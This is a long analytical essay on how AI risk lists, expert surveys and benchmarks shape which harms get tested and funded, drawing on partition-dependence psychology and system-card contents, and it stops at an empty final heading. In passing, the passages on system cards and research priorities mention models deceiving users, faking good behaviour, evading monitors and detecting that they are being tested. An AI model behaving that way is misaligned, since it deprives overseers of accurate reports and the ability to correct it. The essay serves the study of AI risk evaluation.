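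The implied value of a life also changes along the scale. Level 3 starts at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at about 100 casualties or $100 million, so both imply about $1 million per casualty. At level 5 the figure falls to the $100,000 per death mentioned earlier. The draft that Saeri and colleagues tested on six experts set the level 5 financial threshold at $10 billion, which implied $10,000 per death. They raised the threshold because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion in damage every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

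Saeri and colleagues warn that the levels may not match across different kinds of harm. They ask how many deaths would be as bad as systematic voter suppression, which is at the same level as 1 to 99 deaths in their rubric. They used a single rubric because they needed a common scale to compare many kinds of harm, and they adapted the best one they could find, drawing on a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They think making the levels properly equivalent would take a separate Delphi study.

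This is a reasonable defence of the method, because without a shared rubric each expert would have used a private one that nobody else could inspect. But experts who follow the rubric also adopt its trade-offs, so if they agree on the same severity score for two harms, that is not evidence that the harms are equally bad.

A harm can also score low because none of the rubric's scoring areas covers it. The list included possible harm to AI systems themselves, but all ten areas concerned harm to people, property or the environment. Experts struggled to adapt the rubric, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the resulting low scores as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

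### What the average hides

The five risks with the highest mean severity were nearly tied. The table gives each risk's mean severity and chance of catastrophe, first if governments and companies continue as they are and then if they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Mean severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
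| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Weapons and cyberattacks scored only 0.05 points higher than false information, a difference of about 1.5%. Yet experts put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks about 1.6 times as high. The averages are close because experts expected false information to do more damage in every outcome short of catastrophe. Removing the catastrophic level from each average gives the mean severity of the other outcomes:

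weapons and cyberattacks: (3.49 − 5 × 0.210) ÷ 0.790 ≈ 3.09

false information: (3.44 − 5 × 0.128) ÷ 0.872 ≈ 3.21

The greater everyday harm from false information therefore almost cancels out its lower chance of catastrophe. This happens only because the average treats the steps between levels as equal. The step from "negligible" to "minor" might mean a few serious injuries, while the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" might mean hundreds of thousands of deaths. A funder who used the averages would give the two risks nearly equal priority, but one who cared mainly about catastrophes would clearly put weapons and cyberattacks first.

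The difference in the chance of catastrophe is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap slightly, at 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. The panels also differed, with 84 experts reporting expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 71 in false information. If specialists worry most about their own subject, as Saeri and colleagues suspect they might, the difference could partly reflect who rated each risk. The Carnegie Mellon method avoids this problem by having the same people rank every risk.

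Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts to pick a single level for each risk, because that would have hidden the experts' uncertainty. They also published the chance of catastrophe next to each mean, so that information is lost only when someone copies the mean into another list without it.

### What the top level hides

The chance of catastrophe also misses differences in severity, because the top level has no upper limit. That level covers everything from just over a million deaths to human extinction, which would kill about 8,000 times as many people. This is another case of range compression, at the end of the scale where it matters most. Two risks could each have a 15% chance of catastrophe even if the catastrophe would probably kill two million people in one case and two billion in the other.

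Forecasting tournaments that defined "catastrophe" as about 800 million deaths produced much lower estimates of its chance by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%, according to Saeri and colleagues. The higher threshold probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The AI experts could also count an event that killed nobody as a catastrophe, such as a $100 billion loss.

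A risk can fairly easily reach the top level through financial losses. One expert doubted that practical precautions could keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years that would be $100 billion, so an expert who summed the losses could call discrimination catastrophic on cost alone. This may help explain why experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the top level had been defined only by deaths, starting at a million, fewer risks might have reached 10%, and weapons might have stood out more.

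The weapons entry is also too broad to isolate weapons uplift. It combines malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so its 21% could reflect fear of expensive cyberattacks as much as fear of pandemics. It overlaps with "dangerous capabilities" too. Saeri and colleagues say an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong under both.

Precautions make the top level even harder to interpret. Experts thought precautions would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, the same figure as for environmental harm. These figures don't measure how many people either catastrophe would kill, though a government could take them as a reason to spend equally on both. The survey also didn't cover which precautions would work or what they would cost, so, like EPA's rankings, it can't show where money would do the most good.

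### Severity and concern

Experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. This time everyone chose from all 24 risks, whatever their specialty. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8% of experts), followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%. Neither disinformation nor loss of consensus reality had made the top five for severity.

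Among the risks that Saeri and colleagues discuss, overreliance had the largest gap between its two rankings, at 20th for severity and eighth for concern. They suggest that people may choose risks that are prominent in their minds when they are outside their own field, or that they may care about something the rubric misses. The rubric does seem to miss part of this harm. Overreliance can make people emotionally dependent on AI and weaken their social ties, and none of its ten areas covers either effect.

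The two questions also measure different things, since a risk can cause concern because it is already happening, even if its worst outcome is limited. One expert chose unequal performance across social groups, loss of consensus reality, and fraud because all three were already happening and needed no speculative breakthrough. An agency that allocated funding by level of concern would therefore spend more on trust and overreliance than one that used severity scores, even if both consulted the same experts.

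Counting top concerns also has a weakness, because the result depends partly on how the list divides the risks. The taxonomy has separate entries for false information, loss of consensus reality and deliberate disinformation, but a single entry for cyberattacks and every kind of weapon.

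## How the categories on a list steer attention and money

The way a list divides harms into entries can change a budget even if nobody's view of the harms changes. Psychologists call this partition dependence. People tend to give each category they see a roughly equal share, then adjust for what they know or prefer, usually by too little. A concern therefore tends to get more money when the list splits it into four entries than when it appears as one.

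The experiments on this effect used charities, student aid, forecasts and company budgets. None used an AI risk list, so applying their results to AI is an inference.

### The pull towards equal shares

*How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment in which people divided a hypothetical donation among one international charity fund and four local ones. People who saw all five funds listed separately gave the international fund 21% on average. People who saw the local funds grouped under a single "local" category gave it 55%. These averages are close to an equal split among five options (20% each) and between two (50% each).

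In another experiment, graduate students advised a university on how to divide financial aid by family income. One group saw five income ranges up to $75,000 and one range above it, while the other saw one range up to $75,000 and five above it. Both groups favoured poorer families, but the first group gave 95.9% of the money to families with incomes up to $75,000, and the second gave them 47.7%. The instructions had described the ranges as arbitrary and invited answers of 0% or 100%.

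In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated the study at Wesleyan University, where students had protested over aid policy and might have had firmer opinions. The results were almost the same, at 94.7% and 49.4%. In a second experiment, participants saw both sets of ranges and used the last digit of their student number to pick one. The effect was still clear, so knowing that the categories could have been different does not prevent it.

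Other replications found smaller effects. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, tested 607 Americans online in a preregistered study. The difference between groups was 2.12 standard deviations in one experiment, down from 3.54 in the original, and 0.43 in another, down from 1.34. Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear effect in three attempts, with 300 participants, to replicate an original experiment in which people took sweets from bowls. The evidence for the effect is therefore stronger when people divide money than when they pick items.

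### Categories also change estimates of likelihood

Partition dependence can affect a risk list before anyone allocates money, because assessors have to estimate how likely each harm is. Fox and Clemen (2005) argue in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people start by giving each of n listed events a probability of 1/n, called an "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little.

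In one study, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study decisions for a living, estimated the probability that the society's membership in five years would fall within each of five ranges. For one group, "more than 1,000" was a single range, and the median estimate of its probability was 12%. The other group saw four ranges above 1,000 and one below, and its estimates for those four added up to 27%.

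Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect of splitting a category but did not remove it. Business students estimated the chance that a stock index would end the year at or below 4,000. For the Jakarta index, which they knew nothing about, the median estimate was 25% when this outcome was one of four ranges and 75% when it was split into three ranges. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the figures were 25% and 50%. People assessing unprecedented AI catastrophes may be closer to the position of the students estimating the Jakarta index, since they have no record of past events to check their estimates against.

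Separate entries do not seem to raise estimates just by reminding people of things they had forgotten. Fox and Clemen tested this explanation by asking which business school would next top a magazine's ranking. Naming Harvard, Stanford and others inside a single option did not raise its estimated probability, but giving each school its own option raised the total. By analogy, a weapons entry may gain little from mentioning pathogens, nerve agents and malware in its description, while a separate entry for each could raise the total.

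Harms without their own entry on a risk list tend to get less attention. In a 1978 experiment that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) describe in *Experimental Business Research Volume III*, people estimated the probabilities of different reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed some causes from the list, only part of the probability those causes had received went to "all other causes". The rest went to the causes still on the list. A developer that relies on an "other risks" entry to cover loss of control or trust erosion could underestimate either in the same way.

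Evidence on probability judgements has also weakened somewhat under replication. FORRT's replication database entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* records a 2025 repeat of a related study as mixed, with support in several scenarios but weaker effects.

### Company budgets across divisions

The closest real-world parallel to dividing a budget among listed risks is a company dividing capital among its business units. Large firms with several businesses tend to use money from strong divisions to subsidise weak ones, which economists have usually attributed to internal politics. In *Corporate Capital Allocation*, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) proposed that executives also tend to divide money equally. Using archival data, they found that firms' allocations were biased towards equal shares across however many business units each firm had.

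The researchers could not separate this habit from politics in archival data, because division heads lobby for money, so they also asked experienced managers to divide capital within an imaginary firm, where there was nobody to please. The allocations still varied with the firm's structure. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report an early version of this work, in which executive MBA students all received the same information about a firm with three product divisions and six regional subdivisions. Health Care, which had only one subdivision, received a median of 33% from students who divided the money among the three divisions and 20% from those who divided it among the six subdivisions.

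A pull towards equal shares only partly explains how firms divide capital. *The Effects of Relative Size, Profitability, and Growth on Corporate Capital Allocations* reports that both the smallest and the largest segments get more than expected, the largest probably because they have influence. An AI developer's risk categories may work similarly if each has its own team. A small team could gain from the pull towards equality, and a large one from its influence with management.

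According to Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, an earlier study of conglomerates found less bias towards equal allocation where managers owned a larger stake in the company. Nobody at an AI developer has a comparable personal stake in preventing a rare harm to outsiders, so incentives may do less to correct the bias for catastrophic risks.

### A budget of 12 units

Suppose an evaluation team has 12 units of money to spend on a list of six harms. Two are catastrophic: weapons uplift and loss of control. Four concern trust: election disinformation, deepfakes, false answers from chatbots, and falling confidence in AI. If the team splits the money equally, each harm gets 2 units, so the catastrophic harms get 4 in total and the trust harms get 8.

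If someone merges the four trust entries into one, the list has three entries and each gets 4 units. Catastrophic harms then get 8 units, double their previous budget, although no estimate of likelihood or severity has changed. If the drafter instead keeps the four trust entries and splits weapons into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, catastrophic harms have five of nine entries and get about 6.7 units.

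Few teams would follow equal shares exactly. Dividing the change observed in the experiments by the change that equal shares would produce gives a rough idea of how far people move in that direction. A result of 0 means the categories had no effect, and 1 means answers moved by the full amount.

| Task | Observed change | Change under equal shares | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision analysts forecasting their society's size | 12% to 27% | 20% to 80% | 0.25 |
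| Students forecasting a familiar stock index | 25% to 50% | 25% to 75% | 0.50 |
| Students dividing financial aid, Wesleyan replication | 49% to 95% | 17% to 83% | 0.68 |
| Executive students dividing a firm's capital | 20% to 33% | 17% to 33% | 0.78 |
| Students forecasting an unfamiliar stock index | 25% to 75% | 25% to 75% | 1.00 |
| Donors choosing between international and local charities | 21% to 55% | 20% to 50% | 1.13 |

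In the 12-unit example, merging the trust entries would move 4 units at a pull of 1, about 3 at the executive students' level, and 1 at the decision analysts' level. Even the smallest shift is a twelfth of the budget. These figures mix means with medians and forecasts with spending, so they indicate a range but cannot predict what an AI team would do.

Headings within a list can matter as much as the number of entries. In another experiment that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe, students divided retirement savings first between two fictional firms, then among the stocks, bonds and property that the firms sold. Property got a median of 38% of the money when one firm sold only property, and 20% or 24% when that firm also sold bonds or stocks.

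The 2025 expert survey lists 24 AI risks in seven groups of unequal size. A funder who divided money equally among the risks would give 4.2% each to false information and dangerous AI capabilities. A funder who divided it equally among the groups, then equally within each group, would give 7.1% to false information, whose group has two risks, and 2.4% to dangerous capabilities, whose group has six. The second funder would spend three times as much on false information as on dangerous capabilities without having judged it to be worse.

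Very long lists may instead lead people to focus on a few items. Having many funds to choose from seems to make retirement savers stop dividing their money equally and concentrate it in a few safe choices. A team with a list of 24 AI risks might likewise pick the few it already understands, which could favour embarrassing output over loss of control.

### More entries, more weight

Some organisations score options on several weighted criteria. Splitting a criterion into parts can raise its total weight, an effect researchers call the splitting bias. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked business students to weight the features of possible jobs. One group gave "job security" a weight of 0.30. Another group was shown it as two features and gave 0.20 to the firm's stability and 0.24 to personal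 job security, a total of 0.44.

A shift of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose a register gives trust a weight of 0.30 and physical harm 0.70. A scandal rates 4 for trust and 1 for physical harm, and an accident rates 1 and 3:

scandal: 0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 1 = 1.90

accident: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 3 = 2.40

If the register splits trust into two criteria and their total weight rises to 0.44, the scandal scores 2.32 and the accident 2.12. The scandal now ranks first, although neither event's ratings have changed.

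The students did weight features differently. When they had at least four to weight, about 80% gave the most important feature more than three times the weight of the least important. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models people as starting from equal weights and adjusting too little, and uses the model to estimate the weights they would have given without the bias.

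Researchers dispute how consistently this happens to individuals. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) notes that averages across a large group move towards equal weights, so an average can suggest a bias that few members of the group have. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found that splitting a criterion can either raise or lower its weight, and suggests that people report the order of their priorities better than the strength. A small committee can therefore expect its weights to depend on the structure of the list, but cannot be sure in which direction.

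### Categories as a signal

The way a list is grouped can also sway people who must choose a single item, such as the next harm to test, and so cannot give each category an equal share. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein showed 299 people menus of six items from two categories, with one category's items listed separately and the other's packed into a single line. Everyone could choose any of the six, and some participants would receive what they chose. People were 36 percentage points more likely to choose an item from a category when its items had separate lines.

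The researchers first suspected that separate lines attract attention. If so, people choosing among unpleasant options should have avoided the ones with their own lines, but they did not. Later experiments instead supported the idea that people take a detailed category as a sign of what others usually choose.

It may be reasonable to infer a government's priorities from how many entries its official AI risk list gives each topic. A government that gives disinformation three entries probably does care about it, and a company may want to test what regulators care about. But sometimes the number of entries reflects only how many papers the compilers found or how an earlier taxonomy divided the subject. Readers who treat such a list as a statement of priorities would be inferring priorities that the compilers didn't intend to express.

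### Judging harms side by side or alone

A mixed list also determines which harms people compare. Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which someone sees several options together, from separate evaluation, in which each person sees only one. The two can produce opposite preferences.

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one ($24 against $20), while people who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19). Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they can compare it with another dictionary.

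Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) describes a similar reversal in charitable giving. People who consider one cause at a time give more to protect dolphins than to check farm workers for skin cancer. Those who consider both together favour the farm workers, because the comparison makes them notice that only one cause concerns humans.

A chatbot scandal is like the torn cover because everyone can see at once that it is bad. The size of a catastrophe is harder to judge alone, because a million deaths and ten million both sound terrible. If AI harms follow the same pattern, a scandal should seem most important when a committee considers it separately, and less important when it is listed with weapons uplift. A mixed list would then draw more attention to catastrophic harms, contrary to the worry that it draws attention away from them.

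The scandal could also gain from the comparison. A 0.1% chance is hard to judge on its own but looks tiny beside 90%, so a list that shows probabilities prominently could make the catastrophe seem remote. The effect depends on which differences the page makes easy to see. Death tolls shown side by side would favour the catastrophe, while likelihood ratings or examples from recent news would favour the scandal.

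Grouping can also make the options within a group less appealing. *Comparison, Grouping, and Preference* reports that when options have real advantages and disadvantages, comparing them makes each less attractive, and that people mostly compare options within the same group. Proposed tests for deepfakes and disinformation could therefore make each other less attractive if both were listed under "trust", while a weapons test with its own heading would avoid the comparison. This would add to the effect of merging the trust entries. But the finding is about things people want to have, and may not apply to harms they want to prevent.

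### Whether one worry displaces another

Some critics of mixed lists assume that concern is limited, so attention to one danger reduces attention to another. The psychologist Elke Weber and others have called this the "finite pool of worry". On this view, people who become more anxious about a war or a recession should become less anxious about climate change.

The COVID-19 pandemic severely tested the idea that a new danger displaces worry about an existing one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed British residents before the pandemic and again in June 2020, and found little sign that it had displaced concern about climate change. Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, found that worry about the two tended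 to rise together. Attention to climate change did fall, however, with people discussing it less as the pandemic took over the news.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

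These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public care less about bias, but weaker evidence about risk lists. Participants read headlines for a few minutes, whereas staff may work from a list for years. The experiments also mainly tested whether catastrophe distracts people from present harms, while the main worry about a mixed list is that present harms will distract them from catastrophe.

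Participants could worry about every harm at once, but money and staff time are limited. If a team has 12 units of budget and spends 8 on trust, only 4 remain for catastrophic harms, however worried its members are about both. Attention seems to be more limited than worry but less limited than money or staff time.

### AI safety research and funding by type of harm

Research on AI's harms is divided between two communities, whatever official lists contain. The AI ethics community has concentrated on injustice and harms that people already experience, and the AI safety community on anticipating dangers from more capable systems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers, and had an AI model rate how far each paper engaged with the other community. They classified 95.4% as disengaged. Of the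 other 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other community without integrating its ideas, 32 attacked it, and 59 tried to connect the two.

The 95.4% figure probably overstates the hostility between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper could get the lowest rating by never mentioning the other field. Someone who writes about screening DNA orders has little reason to discuss biased hiring software. They also found shared concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

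The paper counts also don't show that the two kinds of harm receive equal effort. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, while the safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, so different sources would have produced different totals. A paper may also represent a month's work by one student or a year's work by a large team, and much of developers' own testing never becomes a paper.

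A risk list may have less influence when separate communities fund work on different harms. If one funder pays only for work on bias and another only for work on loss of control, neither has to compare the two, so merging the entries on a government's list may leave both budgets unchanged. A list should have more influence inside an organisation that funds both, such as a developer or a public institute.

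Large grant calls in 2025 often set money aside for one type of problem before anyone applied. In February, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research, mostly on making AI systems aligned or controllable. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Proposals on loss of control therefore did not have to compete with proposals on public trust for this money. Partition dependence could still affect how such a programme divides its money among its own topics.

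In July 2026, an international group of more than 100 contributors set out research priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The document presents them partly by policy area, with separate entries for areas including cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, and loss of control. It is meant to inform funding, but it sets priorities within each area and does not divide a budget between areas.

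It also gives a good reason not to allocate research money by severity alone. For child sexual abuse material and similar images, the contributors consider the science comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. For loss of control, they want new kinds of evaluation that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A harm can therefore deserve urgent action and still need less new research than another. Dividing the money equally or ranking harms by expected loss would miss this difference.

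None of these sources divides total spending in 2025 or 2026 between trust harms and catastrophic harms. Adding up grant calls would not produce that breakdown, because they exclude developers' internal budgets and a single project may serve several purposes. Research on making models more honest, for instance, could reduce both chatbot falsehoods and the risk of a system deceiving its overseers.

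### No study isolates the effect of an AI risk list

No study cited here isolates the effect of a mixed AI risk list on testing or spending. The partition experiments changed the categories and measured allocations, but on subjects other than AI. Hoes and Gilardi studied AI, but they varied headlines and measured concern. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted papers but did not compare researchers who used different lists.

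The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give evaluation staff at developers and public institutes the same descriptions of AI harms and the same budget, randomly vary whether the trust entries were separate or merged, and compare how participants divided the money. Another group could see only the catastrophic harms, with a fixed sum to spend on them, which would show whether separating these harms from the trust entries matters more than the number of entries. The result would be more convincing if the choices had real consequences, for example if a funder promised to spend a small sum as the participants decided.

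Changes in developers' policies, such as OpenAI's removal of persuasion and Google's addition of manipulation in 2025, offer a less direct test. If spending on persuasion tests then fell at OpenAI and rose at Google, the changes to the lists might be the cause. But each company revised its list because its priorities had changed, and those new priorities could have changed its spending even without a list.

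## Which harms AI tests cover

Some harms are much cheaper to test for than others, and this alone could lead testers to favour those harms, however a risk list groups its entries. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of this problem. In its model, an employer pays a worker to do several tasks but can measure the results of only some of them. A bonus for measured results draws effort away from the other tasks. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

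With one measured task and one unmeasured task, whether a bonus helps depends on the sign of this expression:

B₁ − B₂ × k

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task. The number of hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each hour added to the measured one is k. The worker's dislike of risk and the accuracy of the measurement affect the size of the best bonus, but not its sign.

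Suppose an AI developer considers rewarding its test team for checking more chatbot replies. An extra hour of checking replies is worth 4 units, an hour of weapons testing is worth 10, and each extra hour on replies takes half an hour from weapons testing. The net value of each extra hour on replies is 4 − 10 × 0.5 = −1, so the bonus would leave the developer worse off, even though checking replies is useful in itself. If checking replies took no time from weapons testing, the net value would be 4 and the bonus would help.

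Holmstrom and Milgrom used the model to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. The model also gives employers a reason to put measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a bonus for the measurable tasks cannot take effort away from the others.

A place on a public leaderboard, or a score that a release committee can read in a minute, could have the same effect on an AI test team as a financial reward. But applying the model to AI testing is an inference, and evaluators who care about preventing catastrophes may do the hard work without a reward.

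### What makes a harm cheap to test

Rude, hateful and false replies are cheap to test for because software can both send the questions and grade the answers. For example, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, makes a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) called AILuminate. The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 private prompts, and a group of AI models grades the replies. Once someone has built such a test, running it on another chatbot costs little.

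Measuring weapons uplift directly costs far more, because an uplift study needs volunteers and often a laboratory. Developers mostly use proxy tests instead, but specialists still have to write them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests for a life-science research model, including troubleshooting virology experiments and a screen of how coronaviruses enter cells.

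Tests of dangerous abilities can also cause damage, as the Hugging Face breach showed. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Containing a model properly adds to the cost of testing it.

Nobody can measure a model's effect on public trust before people use it, so benchmarks measure proxies instead. For election advice, AILuminate's graders check whether a reply contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. A chatbot therefore passes if it gives the wrong polling day with a disclaimer, and fails if it gives the right day without one. This rule makes grading quick and consistent, but a reply that passes can still cause someone to miss an election.

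### What 194,955 benchmark questions cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, the best-known count of what public tests cover, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. They had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with the capabilities and tendencies that the EU Code of Practice names as sources of systemic risk. The model's labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions.

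| What the question tests | Questions | Average share of each benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
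| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

Each benchmark counts equally in the percentages, whatever its size. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one question can have several labels, so the 61.6% and 31.2% can include some of the same questions.

Much of the imbalance in the table comes from the choice of benchmarks, so the table is weaker evidence that testing neglects catastrophes than it first appears. MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions on 57 subjects, supplied 59% of the corpus and more than four-fifths of the questions labelled as hallucination. Most got that label because a wrong answer to a factual question is a falsehood. A law exam question therefore counts as a test for hallucination, even though its author meant it only to test knowledge of the law.

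The same generous labelling makes trust-related harms look well covered. Prandi and colleagues grouped the labels under the Code's four main risks and assigned 88.2% of all questions to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to CBRN weapons and 0.4% to loss of control. Nearly all of the questions assigned to manipulation are about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. On this evidence, the six benchmarks cover manipulation almost as poorly as weapons.

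The corpus also omits the tests most likely to cover catastrophic harm. Prandi and colleagues surveyed the documents of five large developers and found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used biological tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic risks. These tests are not among the six benchmarks, and neither are the specialised, often confidential evaluations by outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Prandi and colleagues left these out deliberately because they wanted to examine what companies publicly present as standard evidence. Their approach is a fair way to assess whether popular benchmarks can prove compliance with the Code, and their conclusion that the benchmarks cannot do so alone holds up. But the six benchmarks are a poor guide to what developers test.

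The study also cannot show that a risk list caused the imbalance. All six benchmarks are older than the Code, most by several years, and most of their designers set out to measure knowledge or reasoning.

In *AIR-Bench 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies into 45 groups, then checked which groups three existing safety benchmarks covered. SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier benchmarks, covered 32. HarmBench, which concentrated on catastrophic risks, covered only 12. All three omitted several forms of discrimination, non-consensual nudity, sowing social division, and discouraging people from taking part in democracy.

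Cost alone does not easily explain these gaps. Testing whether a chatbot refuses to write a leaflet that discourages voting costs no more than testing whether it refuses to write malware. Habit may explain more, since benchmark designers often borrow their categories from earlier benchmarks.

### What developers test before release

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) devotes most of its early chapters to harms that Prandi and colleagues found almost nowhere. The chapter lengths in this table are approximate because they are based on the page where each chapter starts.

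| Chapter | Main subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety | Harmful content, including replies to users under 18 | 6 |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and hidden instructions | 4 |
| Health | Medical answers and mental health conversations | 2 |
| Hallucinations | False statements, including cases that users flagged | 1 |
| Alignment | Obeying restrictions, deceiving users, faking good behaviour | 23 |
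| Monitorability | Whether overseers can follow and check what the model is doing | 28 |

Alignment and monitorability, the two subjects closest to loss of control, take up 51 of these 64 pages. Monitor evasion gets about 12 pages, whereas the six benchmarks had no question on evading oversight. Hallucination, the most common label in the benchmark study, gets one page. A later chapter on OpenAI's preparedness policy adds more pages on catastrophic harms, covering weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. None of the six chapters' titles or subheadings mentions elections, persuasion or public trust.

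Some tests cover both reputational and catastrophic harms. The alignment chapter includes a test of whether the model deceives users when its search tool is broken. A model that invents search results misleads its user and embarrasses its developer, and the same dishonesty could help a more capable model avoid correction.

Page count is a crude measure of effort because an unfamiliar test takes longer to explain than a standard one, and a benchmark with thousands of prompts may need only a single line. Some text may also be there to protect the company. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on a later card, that many things "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong". This concern resembles Power's secondary risk, although a routine safety result can be both a legal precaution and useful information.

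Government testing of Astra also leaned towards catastrophic harms. The UK's AI Security Institute contributed evaluations to the chapters on alignment and monitorability, and Apollo Research contributed to the alignment chapter. This fits the institute's narrower 2025 remit, but the evidence is limited to what OpenAI published of the institute's work on one model, and the institute may test other harms elsewhere.

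The mix of tests varies with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has three headings for health, two of them on mental health, and again includes hallucination, deception and obedience to restrictions. The life-science model's addendum has eight headings for specific biological and chemical tests but only one each for cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI appears to have concentrated on the danger that a biology model makes most likely. A fixed quota of tests for every entry on a list would discourage that focus.

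Anthropic's system cards also cover everyday and catastrophic harms together. The *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty, agent safety and alignment. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that Anthropic largely dealt with the problem through new instructions in its chat service. Anthropic reported this decline separately from the model's other results, which allowed readers to see it.

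Developers can run fewer expensive tests by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) opens its risk assessment by saying that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This comparison is sensible if overall capability predicts dangerous capability, but a model could be weaker overall and still be stronger in one dangerous skill.

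Developers' reports cover harms to society as a whole the least. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published about their models, looking for seven kinds of social impact. Half the reports left out even the kind that developers covered most often, and 92% left out the one they covered least. The study also found no outside evaluations of that last kind. Public benchmarks and system cards therefore miss different harms. The popular benchmarks include little on loss of control, which the leading developers now test at length, while developers pay little attention to slow effects on society.

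### Before and after a category moved

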